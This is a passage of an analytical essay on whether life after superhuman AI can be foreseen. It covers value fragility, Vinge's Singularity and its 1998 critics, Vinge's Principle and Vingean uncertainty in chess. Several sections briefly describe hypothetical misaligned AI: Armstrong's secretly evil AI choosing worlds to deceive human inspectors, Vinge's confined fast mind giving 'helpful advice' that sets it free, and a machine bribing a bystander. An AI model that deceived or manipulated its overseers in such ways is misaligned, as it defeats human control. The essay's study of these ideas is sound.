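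### A small target

Yudkowsky doesn't think many bad futures would be strange. In *Value is Fragile*, from the same month as the Fun Theory essays, he says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and whose life stories he could never understand. "That's what the Future looks like if things go right," he writes. If things go wrong, he expects a dull universe that a machine has filled with paperclips because its only goal is to make them.

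If only 20% of bad futures are strange, learning that a future is strange raises its chance of being good from 10% to 33%. Whether a universe of paperclips counts as strange depends on what "strange" means. It would astonish anyone, but anyone could tell from their own moral views what is wrong with it, so it is familiar by the standard used earlier for weirdtopias.

But the same essay also gives a reason to lower the 10%. Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth if it isn't shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He thinks that losing just one part of human value can ruin the whole. A mind with all our values except a dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience for ever. Without our concern that feelings should be about something real, it might endlessly feel the thrill of discovery without discovering anything. If it didn't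 value experience, it might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is not sure that this is possible. If the chance of a good future starts at only 1%, and 20% of bad futures are strange, strangeness raises that chance to about 4%, so a good future would still be very unlikely even though strangeness is quite good evidence for it.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had read all the posts leading up to this conclusion and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had just been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. Another commenter argued that a paperclip maker would not be dull, because it would have to master nanotechnology, fusion and the dismantling of planets.

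Such a universe might be interesting to watch, but there may be nobody in it to watch. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities that might make an alien species worth befriending. He guesses that evolved aliens have a high chance of feeling something like pleasure and pain and a medium chance of getting bored as we do. For a machine built to make paperclips, he lowers these chances to medium and low. Another commenter accepted that a carelessly chosen goal would produce a dull universe if one agent pursued it with overwhelming power, but expected a different result from many competing agents. This difference seems crucial, because if one system shapes everything, any value it lacks stays missing, while competing systems may lack different values.

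Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that the target is small, but their target is much better than a merely good future. They call a future "mostly-great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and "near-best" if it achieves at least 90%. By their measure, one future is twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better one and extinction is as good as getting the other for certain.

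They suggest that value may work like a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9% of the others scores only 0.48. A society that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a high average, 0.77, but its product is 0.04. The factor it fails on could be something its citizens never think about, such as how it treats digital minds.

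Their more systematic argument is about how value grows with the resources that a civilisation uses. If it grows in proportion, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value has a ceiling, the answer depends on how good things *g* combine with bad things *b*. One option is to assess them separately, so that total value is *f*(*g*) + *h*(*b*), where *f* levels off. Past a certain point, extra goods hardly count, so they can't make up for the bads. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the argument, says that spending one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of all resources on bad things is enough to stop a future from being mostly great. The other option is to subtract first, so that total value is *f*(*g* − *b*). Goods can then offset far more bads,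 but this has an odd result. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out a million galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system takes the future from being as good as extinction to being mostly great.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, objected in the comments on the summary that if value is so fragile, any effort to improve the future will still leave many factors wrong. Raising the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth would be a tenfold gain but still almost nothing. He thinks we should work toward worlds where wealth, better knowledge and better bargaining make things go right systematically. MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but may not be if there are only five. Another reader proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off. MacAskill agreed that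 this avoids the problem of the extra solar system, but thought it would probably count near-term extinction as a good thing.

None of this makes a merely good future unlikely. The "common-sense utopia" that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe has a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people and almost no animal suffering. It is better than any society that has existed, even though on some views it achieves a tiny fraction of the value of the best possible future. One of the two conceded in a 2026 forum thread, *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, that describing such futures as fractions of the best can make them sound barren when they need not be. But their argument gives reason to doubt that a society must be close to ideal if its people are content and a visitor can find nothing wrong with it.

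### Whose approval counts

If a visitor's shock proves little, she might ask the residents instead, but this is difficult in a universe of pure pleasure, which Karnofsky puts at the radical end of his scale of utopias. In one version he mentions, people repeat a single nice moment for ever, with no memory of the past to make it boring. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss similar "happiness machines", which are in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A universe of such machines might be close to the best possible if wellbeing consists only of how experiences feel, but it loses almost all its value if wellbeing also requires knowledge, friendship and beauty. The machines' approval would not decide between these theories, because it adds nothing to the bliss if only feelings count, and the machines could not notice what they were missing if other things count too.

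In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state shapes what citizens think of their society. It grows them in bottles, fixes their caste before birth, teaches them in their sleep to like their place and gives them a pleasant drug for bad days. Nearly everyone is content. An Epsilon, whose brain the state starved of oxygen before birth, likes running a lift because the hatchery conditioned him to like it. Only a few characters can compare this life with another, and they disagree. John, who grew up outside and has read Shakespeare, rejects it and claims the right to be unhappy. Mustapha Mond, one of the world's rulers, has also read Shakespeare and defends it. Helmholtz Watson, a discontented writer, accepts exile on an island. Their opinions are better evidence about the society than the Epsilons' contentment, because each of them could have come to a different conclusion.

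Readers also need to work out which parts of a fictional society horrify them. Karnofsky observes that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but that people who want to be monogamous don't generally face pressure to change. He thinks the result is more good than bad. Huxley presented casual sex and compulsion together, so a reader in 1932 might not have known which of them upset her.

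Everyone's opinions come from some upbringing, including those of Huxley's readers, so we can't dismiss people's approval of their society just because it has a cause. But suppose a government puts something in the water that makes people approve of whoever governs them. They would approve of thieves as warmly as of honest rulers, so their approval would not be evidence of which they had. Approval is evidence only to the extent that people would have withheld it from something worse. Gentler methods could also make approval uninformative. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people could one day engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. The parents' agreement beforehand would count for something if they knew the alternatives, but nobody could ask the children until after their preferences had been set.

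That leaves the visitor's own considered judgement, the standard used earlier to decide whether a society was a weirdtopia. To show how even this can fail, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong invented "siren worlds", which look good but are bad, the reverse of a weirdtopia. He imagines people asking a secretly evil superintelligent AI to design future worlds for them to inspect. Constraints force the AI to be honest in everything except its choice of which worlds to show. A universe is too complicated to inspect fully, so the AI can show them one that is irresistible wherever they look and full of misery everywhere else.

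Someone drawn to a strange society may find it hard to tell whether it is good or bad. The siren world that Armstrong thinks would fool him starts out complicated, wrong and scary, with a hint of something more. As he looks deeper, it seems to teach him about his own values and resolves each of his doubts. Yudkowsky describes a similar experience in *Eutopia is Scary*. He filled an imaginary world with arguably good ideas that offended him, and it became so seductive that he had to make a serious effort to resist it. He began to think that getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea. He suspects that such a world is more of a trap when it fits one person too well, and he advises against picturing a better future in too much detail.

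Armstrong's trap can occur without an evil AI. A search through all possible worlds for the one that most impresses an inspector will tend to find worlds that are extremely good at impressing inspectors. A real eutopia would probably lose, because its people wouldn't focus on looking happy for her. The inspector's considered judgement is therefore much better evidence about a society that arose for other reasons than about one chosen because she would approve of it.

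Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. People could pick at random from the worlds that seem acceptable, or choose among the results of 25 real yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions give 2<sup>25</sup> worlds, about 33 million, which is probably too few for a siren world to turn up by accident, provided that none of the options is itself an AI trying to impress the inspectors. But a smaller search also finds fewer very good worlds. He thinks choosing the best of a thousand random worlds would be quite safe, but finding a good one would probably take at least a trillion, and the danger grows with the number searched.

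## What Vinge claimed and how his critics answered

Vinge claimed that people living now cannot describe the world after superhuman intelligence. Without some description, nobody can judge that world, even mistakenly. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) gives his reasons. Five years later, thirteen critics commented on the idea, and he replied to each. By the end of the exchange, he was defending a milder claim than the one he is famous for.

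### From superhuman minds to a wall

Vinge based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that if people can build a machine that equals a human, there is little doubt that they can build a better one shortly afterwards.

Vinge next compared how fast animals, humans and machines can solve problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each solution on living creatures. Humans can try solutions in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would accelerate progress again, and could also help build better minds. Vinge concluded that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

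Vinge concluded that the new era would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals, so people would have to throw away their models of the world. Writers of "hard" science fiction were the first to find that they could not predict this era, because they try to say specifically what technology will do.

Vinge gives two reasons why life after superhuman intelligence cannot be imagined. The first is the amount of change. Hardly anyone claims to know how people will live in a million years, so if that much change happens by 2100, hardly anyone can know how people will live in 2100. The second is that a mind unlike ours may do things that humans would never think of, however long they tried. The first reason depends on progress speeding up enormously, while the second could hold even if superhuman minds took centuries to arrive.

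### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge distinguishes weak from strong superhumanity while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over several years of his own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge calls this fast thinking weak superhumanity. He guesses that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at that speed would give it more than 57,000 years of thought.

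Strong superhumanity is a difference in the mind itself. Vinge admits that he can't say precisely what it would be like. For comparison, he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He thinks the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

Vinge complained that most speculation about superhuman minds used the weak model, and thought that our best guesses about the later world would come from considering the strong one. His claim depends on the strong model. An academy that had been in session since the middle of the last ice age would reach conclusions that are very hard to forecast, but its members would still be people and could explain their work to a patient outsider. Vinge later wrote that speeding up uploads, which are human minds copied into computers, would make them superhuman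 to the outside world but not much greater within themselves. Max More, a philosopher and one of the thirteen critics, added that a very fast human mind would still have to wait for experimental results and would need the cooperation of slower people.

Vinge's dog example makes it plausible that speed alone can't turn a dog into a person. But his argument also requires that a mind could exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds a dog's. The example doesn't show this, and the paper has no direct evidence for it. When Vinge asks what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, he says he has "only analogies to point to".

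### What he predicted anyway

In the same paper, Vinge made several predictions about life after superhuman intelligence. Strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate at variable bandwidths (amounts of information per second), some far higher than speech or writing allows. They would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self would grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. Minds of roughly human ability would still have jobs, some as components of larger minds. Vinge expected a few of these human-level minds to be very human-like, but so one-sidedly dedicated to a task that we would put them in a mental hospital today.

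Vinge's predictions about superhuman minds could turn out to be false. Such minds might, for example, remain separate individuals forever and prefer to talk slowly. Since he made predictions that could be wrong, he can't have thought the later world wholly unknowable, whatever he told interviewers.

Most of what Vinge predicted follows from what the technology would allow. Software can be copied, and a cable can carry more information than a voice can. He doesn't say what the merged minds would talk about or which problems they would choose. This suggests that the minds' decisions are much harder to imagine than their circumstances.

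### Three claims under one name

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he organised the 1998 exchange because people had been talking about the Singularity for years, but their conversations ranged so widely that nobody examined any one idea for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson and Yudkowsky. Good, Marvin Minsky and Freeman Dyson were among those who didn't. After Vinge replied, anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people with high hopes for technology.

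The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that "the singularity" had at least three meanings, which he called Superintelligence (superhuman minds will exist), Verticality (progress will become extremely fast) and Unpredictability (we cannot know what the later world will be like). He pointed out that the third is a strong claim, well beyond the claim that we know little about that world now. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom was not at all sure that the third would hold even if the other two did.

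Superintelligence and very rapid change need not make the future unpredictable, as an example Bostrom used for another purpose shows. He imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. If somebody built one and it worked at tremendous speed, the claims Superintelligence and Verticality would both be true. Yet anyone who knew its purpose could predict the state of the universe rather well, without knowing how the machine would achieve it. The future can also be unpredictable without superhuman minds. A monk in 1100 could not have foreseen the present, which ordinary people brought about.

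Bostrom also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many agents competed, he thought part of their behaviour should be predictable from economics. And since people would create these minds, a forecaster could list the values that influential people were likely to give them, and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each set of values. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because the future would run along one of a few tracks to its end.

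Bostrom saw that such a forecast could leave out a great deal. Someone who knows that a machine will maximise pleasure may still not know which physical structures produce the most of it, or what the pleasure would feel like. The forecast also assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend to. Bostrom allowed that they could make a serious mistake, in which case knowing the builders well might reveal little about the machine. He showed that the existence and speed of superhuman minds don't by themselves make the future unpredictable, but it could still be unpredictable if nobody knew what those minds wanted.

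Another critic, the physicist Michael Nielsen, asked what "unknowable" could mean. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone following the campaign could predict that he was much more likely to win. By this standard, a forecaster who can rule out a few possibilities knows something about the future, and the laws of physics rule some out. In 1982 researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. They had discovered a limit on all future technology without knowing what that technology would be.

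Vinge had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal might be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively, but he accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could reach. Limits of this kind, such as the impossibility of sending a signal faster than light, still leave open most questions about how people will live. Nielsen was unsure how much we could say about social and political institutions.

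### Where the curve bends and where the view ends

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on the long-term future, divided the subject differently, into three meanings that the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick summarised in the 1998 exchange. In the "transcension", people augment or upload themselves until they become something completely different and unknowable. The "inflexion point" is the moment when progress begins to slow down. The "prediction horizon", or wall, is the date after which we can't predict or understand much because things have become too weird.

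Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, gives the inflexion point an exact mathematical form. Knowledge, *X*, grows at the rate *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*, where *K* is everything that can be known and *r* is a constant. Growth is almost exponential at first, is fastest when people know half of what there is to know, and then slows as discoveries run out. If "singularity" means this inflexion point, the years after it should become easier to forecast, because each decade would bring less that was new.

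Transcension is a change in the people who go through it, whereas a prediction horizon depends on the observer's position, so somebody could live beyond our horizon without having transcended. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a future we can't make out.

Vinge replied that the prediction horizon was part of what he had meant by a singularity, a place where a smooth, simple model fails and "some more complicated description is necessary". He didn't mean that anything becomes infinite. If a more complicated description is necessary, presumably one is possible, so the failure of our present models wouldn't prove that nobody could find better ones.

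In the mailing-list posts that Hanson selected (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), participants argued about whether anyone could ever reach the Singularity. Michael Lorrey thought no one could, because people who enhanced their own intelligence would see further ahead, and the incomprehensible part of the future would keep receding. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would experience a horizon, but he preferred the word "Singularity" for two reasons. "Horizon" suggested the technological changes of the past, which people had adapted to, and he expected this one to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. It also suggested that the traveller remains the same person. One might call a child an enhanced embryo, he wrote, but the change is so large that the metaphor no longer seems right.

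### The goldfish

Outside the 1993 paper, Vinge had compared people living after the Singularity to goldfish, which are "permanently clueless" about human life. Hanson thought the comparison wrongly assumed that creatures can be ranked on a single line of intelligence and that none can understand anything much further along it.

Hanson argued that the important division is between general systems and restricted ones. A general system can express a very wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans became general when they acquired language. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, so they would fail just as badly with a creature much stupider than a human. Some very stupid computer programs, by contrast, can take in almost anything that a person explains in enough detail. Hanson expected that humans, who have language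 and several sciences of the mind, could understand a good deal about many possible minds more capable than their own. He thought our view of the future would fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stop at a wall.

The distinction is a good one, and it removes most of the force of the goldfish comparison. But following an explanation is easier than predicting something without one. A good physicist of 1700 could probably have learned quantum mechanics from a patient visitor, but could not have predicted it. Generality also doesn't determine how long understanding would take. A person with a pencil can work through any computer program one step at a time, but at one step a second, a billion steps would take almost 32 years. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that we could never understand superhuman minds than against the claim that we can't predict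 what they will do.

His partial answer to this was that a group can often cope with a system too complex for one person, and he thought humanity as a whole had no such limit. He also thought we could develop new concepts of mind for ourselves, and pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. That is encouraging, but those researchers know the laws a quantum computer must obey, and nobody has comparable laws for superhuman minds.

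Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, tried to repair the comparison rather than reject it. Since insects may not understand anything, he asked whether the simple model of the world built into their instincts also works on humans. To a large extent it does. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is also a sensible response to a person with a net, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived among people. None of them needs to understand human society to do this. Finney suggested that we might likewise be able to predict a few simple things about posthumans, while most of their mental life remained far beyond us.

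Lice, however, adapted to human bodies over a great many generations, in which those that dealt badly with people left fewer descendants. Someone forecasting the first superhuman minds has no such record to learn from. An insect's model also fails when people do something new. A cockroach's instinct to run from large moving objects doesn't protect it from a poison that a chemist invented last year, and the poison matters more to the cockroach than anything else about the chemist. Finney's argument gives us reason to expect some successful predictions, but not necessarily the ones we most want.

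### "Qualitatively less understandable"

Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever match a human mind, but he noticed that more of the critics in this exchange objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. In reply, he reduced his position to two points. He argued that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists it will produce forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

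Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a mind with extraordinarily good intuition whose self-aware part was no deeper than a human's. Huge numbers of unconscious processes would gather and compare information, and the conscious part would use the results to make decisions. People already rely on unconscious processes for much of what they do, so we can imagine such a mind by extrapolating from our own.

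Damien Sullivan, another participant, wrote that in one sense the Singularity had already happened. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, yet a company can build one. The company's chief executive has an ordinary human mind but makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of work by others. Vinge himself recalled an audience member in 1982 who believed the Singularity had happened centuries earlier.

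If corporations count as superhuman, people have long predicted superhuman behaviour in outline. An airline that orders a 747 from Boeing can be fairly sure that Boeing will deliver an aeroplane. But a corporation is made up of people, who have familiar motives and can explain their own part of the work to an outsider. It resembles the creature in Vinge's reply because that creature is the easy case. A mind with no human-sized parts would be much less like a corporation.

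Vinge's milder claim is about degree. In his old comparison with Mark Twain, the strong claim puts us in the position of the dog, which could never have predicted television, while the milder one puts us somewhere between the dog and Twain. Even that would make past success at forecasting technology a poor guide to future success.

Hanson accepted most of this. He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable" and was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he couldn't see why Vinge still liked the word. He and Sandberg thought the word stopped people from thinking about the subject at all. Vinge said he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if they arrived gradually, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

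### Whether progress would run away

The milder claim was more or less agreed, so Hanson turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that if our descendants spent another billion years improving their technology, superhuman machines might well appear and we would find it very difficult to envision their world. Vinge's argument from distance depends on a much shorter timescale. He thought superhuman machines would probably take a few decades to appear, followed by a few years of transformation.

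Hanson took Vinge to be saying that faster processors make progress faster, and he offered two facts against this. From a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, progress sped up greatly while human brains ran at the same speed. Computer processors then became enormously faster, but the rate of progress hardly changed. Finney answered that computers might still do too little of the world's total thinking to have much effect, and that simulations might begin to matter only once they were good enough.

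Yudkowsky had published a more explicit model of a runaway. In it, computers as capable as human researchers spend two years doubling the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, after which computing power is infinite. Yudkowsky called this an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. Hanson objected to its assumption that the time needed for a doubling falls in proportion to the thinking devoted to it. If that were right, employing twice as many hardware researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and he didn't expect it to.

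In Sandberg's survey of growth models, the disagreement depends on an exponent. Suppose that knowledge *X* grows at the rate *gX*<sup>φ</sup>, where *g* is a constant. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and *X* is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, *X* becomes infinite at a particular date. Yudkowsky's illustration corresponds roughly to φ = 2. Sandberg doesn't take the infinity literally, and argues that such a model can describe growth accurately for a time and then stop applying. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had told Vinge much the same thing in 1998. He said that any singularity disappears from the equations once they include some resistance, which is always present in the real world. Forecasters who find an infinity in their model should stop trusting that model near that date, but they needn't conclude that no other model would work.

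Writers now usually classify Vinge by his claim about prediction. The forum LessWrong lists the three schools into which Yudkowsky divides the subject: Accelerating Change (represented by the inventor Ray Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). Sandberg, who lists nine meanings of "singularity", also associates Vinge with the prediction horizon, but observes that the 1993 paper uses several of the other meanings as well. The division into schools makes it easy to forget that Vinge needed Good's explosion as a premise. It also shows that some of these ideas conflict. Kurzweil expects exponential trends to continue, but extending a trend past the arrival of superhuman minds means making a prediction about a period that Vinge considered unpredictable.

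In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He questions the premise that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. Even rapid growth can take a while. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years if intelligence doubles every two years. In a model that Bostrom published in 2014, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

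Thorstad thinks that claims like these need unusually strong evidence, partly because fast growth so often stops. In 1960, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014 by spending vastly more on labour and equipment, while the productivity of their research fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

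The chip makers' success can support either side. Each improvement took more research than the last, but their success also shows that progress can stay exponential for over forty years if the supply of research grows fast enough. Machines that could do research would increase that supply. Thorstad's point about falling productivity is compatible with this, and he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. The outcome depends on whether the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the problems get harder. In Sandberg's equation, more researchers raise φ and harder problems lower it.

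If Thorstad is right about growth, Vinge's argument from distance fails, because a million years of change would not arrive in one century. Progress might even stall slightly above the human level, and a mind only a little cleverer than the cleverest person should not be much more baffling than that person. But slow growth could still eventually produce a strongly superhuman mind. If one appeared after three hundred years of gradual improvement, the people of that time might find it only somewhat stranger than the machines they had grown up with, but someone trying to describe it today would have none of those machines to reason from.

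## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than the predictor

Vinge argued that people could know little about superhuman minds, but he never worked out which predictions a gap in intelligence rules out. The answer is fairly exact for chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its engineers played much worse than Kasparov, so they can't have predicted every move it would choose. If they had, they could have beaten him themselves.

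### Vinge's Principle

The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person could predict the exact move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. Whenever she reached a position, she could make that move herself.
3. She would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all its moves.

The article *Vinge's Principle* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, names the conclusion after Vinge. It limits the principle to subjects too complicated for perfect play and to predictors who work without a machine.

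The prediction also has to be exact and complete. A novice can often foresee that Deep Blue will recapture a queen, and she can always foresee its move when only one is legal. She might predict nine moves out of ten and still lose every game because of the tenth. The principle implies only that she will get some moves wrong, not how many. It also applies only to skills that consist entirely of choosing what to do, since a spectator who knows exactly where a gymnast will put her hands still can't perform the routine.

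The principle fails in noughts and crosses because most people learn as children how to force a draw, and no opponent, however intelligent, can do better than that against them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds the reservation that the game's physical setting is more complex than the game itself. A machine that could turn its own circuits into a radio might reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

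The principle also fails if the predictor has a machine that can run the agent's program. A commenter on Arbital's article pointed out that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper, though at one position a second, three minutes of its computation would take her more than 1,100 years. Someone with a second copy of a chess program could predict the first copy's move in three minutes if the program used no randomness, but would not understand the move any better. This method is less useful for predicting a mind that acts in the wider world, because the copy would need a copy of the world to respond to.

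Unpredictability does not show that a system is intelligent. Arbital notes that a program might surprise people by searching among possibilities they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended the chess argument to superintelligent machines. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

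The proof extends the principle from one game to every superintelligence, and it shows that knowing a system's goals isn't enough to predict its actions. In other respects it is weaker than the chess argument. It omits the condition about machines, even though a person could predict the system's decisions by running a copy of it, without becoming smarter. Its definition compares the superintelligence with single people, not with a large organisation. And a superintelligence could be smarter than everyone overall but make some decisions that anybody could foresee, such as carrying an umbrella in the rain.

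Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how far an observer's beliefs change when she sees what the system does. As a rule of thumb, he estimates that this surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the system and the observer. That can't be right in general. If a novice considers 20 moves equally likely, seeing one of them gives her log<sub>2</sub> 20, or about 4.3, bits of information. She gets the same amount whether the player is slightly better than she is, vastly better, or choosing among the 20 at random.

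He also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". The proof doesn't establish this. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't predict its moves, but they could make sure that it never moved a bishop like a knight. An engineer can be certain that a system won't take a particular action without knowing which action it will take. Whether anyone can be that certain about a superintelligence is a serious question, but the answer depends on the system's design and surroundings, which the proof doesn't cover.

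Yampolskiy himself allows for a good deal of prediction. He accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and he cites work by the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld on systems whose details can be worked out only by simulating every step. They found that some of these systems become predictable when described more coarsely, just as we can predict when a kettle will boil without tracking its molecules.

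### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Someone who can't predict a stronger player's moves may still predict the result very well, and the player's strength makes the result easier to predict. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. A novice could give each of them a probability of 5%. Exactly one of the 20 is always played, so the moves she calls 5% likely would happen 5% of the time, which makes her probabilities perfectly calibrated. They would also be almost useless for predicting the game. If she faced 20 equally likely moves on each of 40 turns, her chance of guessing the whole sequence would be about 1 in 10<sup>52</sup>.

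To predict the result she needs only the players' ratings. Chess players use the Elo system, in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, *E* is 0.5. It is 0.91 for a gap of 400 points and 0.99 for a gap of 800. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* puts the free program Stockfish 17 above 3,600 points, while the highest-rated human had 2,839 in August 2025. A gap of 761 gives the program an expected score of almost 0.99. The figure is rough, because programs get their ratings by playing other programs. According to *The main tasks of a semiotics of artificial intelligence*, which discusses an earlier version of Stockfish, its rating on the human scale would in theory be higher still.

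A thought experiment about a second player, RandomBlue, shows how the novice can be so sure of a game's outcome while knowing so little about each move. On every turn, RandomBlue asks her how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each possible move, then picks a move at random with those probabilities. She therefore has the same beliefs about either player's next move, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

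Suppose that in each position exactly one of the 20 moves keeps a winning advantage, and that the novice can't tell which, so she gives each move a 5% probability. Deep Blue picks the winning move every time, while RandomBlue picks it one time in 20. After ten turns, Deep Blue still has its advantage, but the chance that RandomBlue does is about 1 in 10 trillion. The novice can't predict either player's moves, but she knows that only Deep Blue's depend on which move is good.

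Her two sets of beliefs can coexist only because she can't calculate far enough ahead. A person who could work out every continuation would know which move was winning and would stop giving it the same 5% probability as the rest. Because she can't do this, she should suspect that a terrible-looking move by Deep Blue is good for a reason she missed, while the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

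This kind of prediction works only if skill decides the result. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares chess with pinball. In pinball, tiny differences in the ball's path grow with every bounce, so after a few bounces no intelligence could predict where it will go. A superhuman player would still have faster reactions, and could aim for the parts of the table where the ball bounces least. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about ten days ahead, but someone who could seed clouds and correct for errors every day might have some control over it. A forecaster can therefore expect a superhuman mind to avoid relying on things nobody can predict, and to look for ways to steer them.

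### When nobody knows the goal

A chess spectator knows Deep Blue's goal, but people trying to foresee life after superhuman intelligence may not know what the superhuman minds want. Without that knowledge, the rest of the method for predicting a smarter agent fails.

Greater ability makes an agent's results more extreme, but it gives no information about which extreme to expect. Suppose two programs are equally strong, but one tries to win and the other tries to lose. Against a much weaker opponent who is trying to win, the first scores 0.99 and the second, say, 0.01. A spectator who thinks she is equally likely to be watching either program should expect a score of 0.5, and learning that both programs have become far stronger wouldn't help her predict the score. If she is 90% sure the program is trying to win, she should expect about 0.89, and nearly all her remaining doubt is about its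 goal.

The spectator also has a complete list of legal moves, which is why she could give each one 5%. Nobody has such a list for a society. Arbital calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when a person can't conceive of all its possible strategies. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts the person doesn't have, so she wouldn't recognise its plan as good even if she saw it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house could understand a plan to run river water over the walls. But he would have no reason to think an air conditioner would work if he saw a drawing of one, because he wouldn't know that a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates and releases it when it condenses. He could still recognise the result by walking into the room and feeling that it was cool, because he already knew what he wanted.

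Vinge's Principle is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Vinge's claim that people can't imagine life after superhuman intelligence. The principle shows that people can't foresee every decision a superhuman mind will make. Whether they can foresee the kind of world it will bring about depends on how much they know about its aims.

### Tracks and resources

Bostrom tried to supply the missing goal with his track hypothesis. It holds that the world will end up in the state that best satisfies whichever values people give the first superintelligence. He called each such state an attractor and described it as matter arranged to contain as much of the chosen value as possible.

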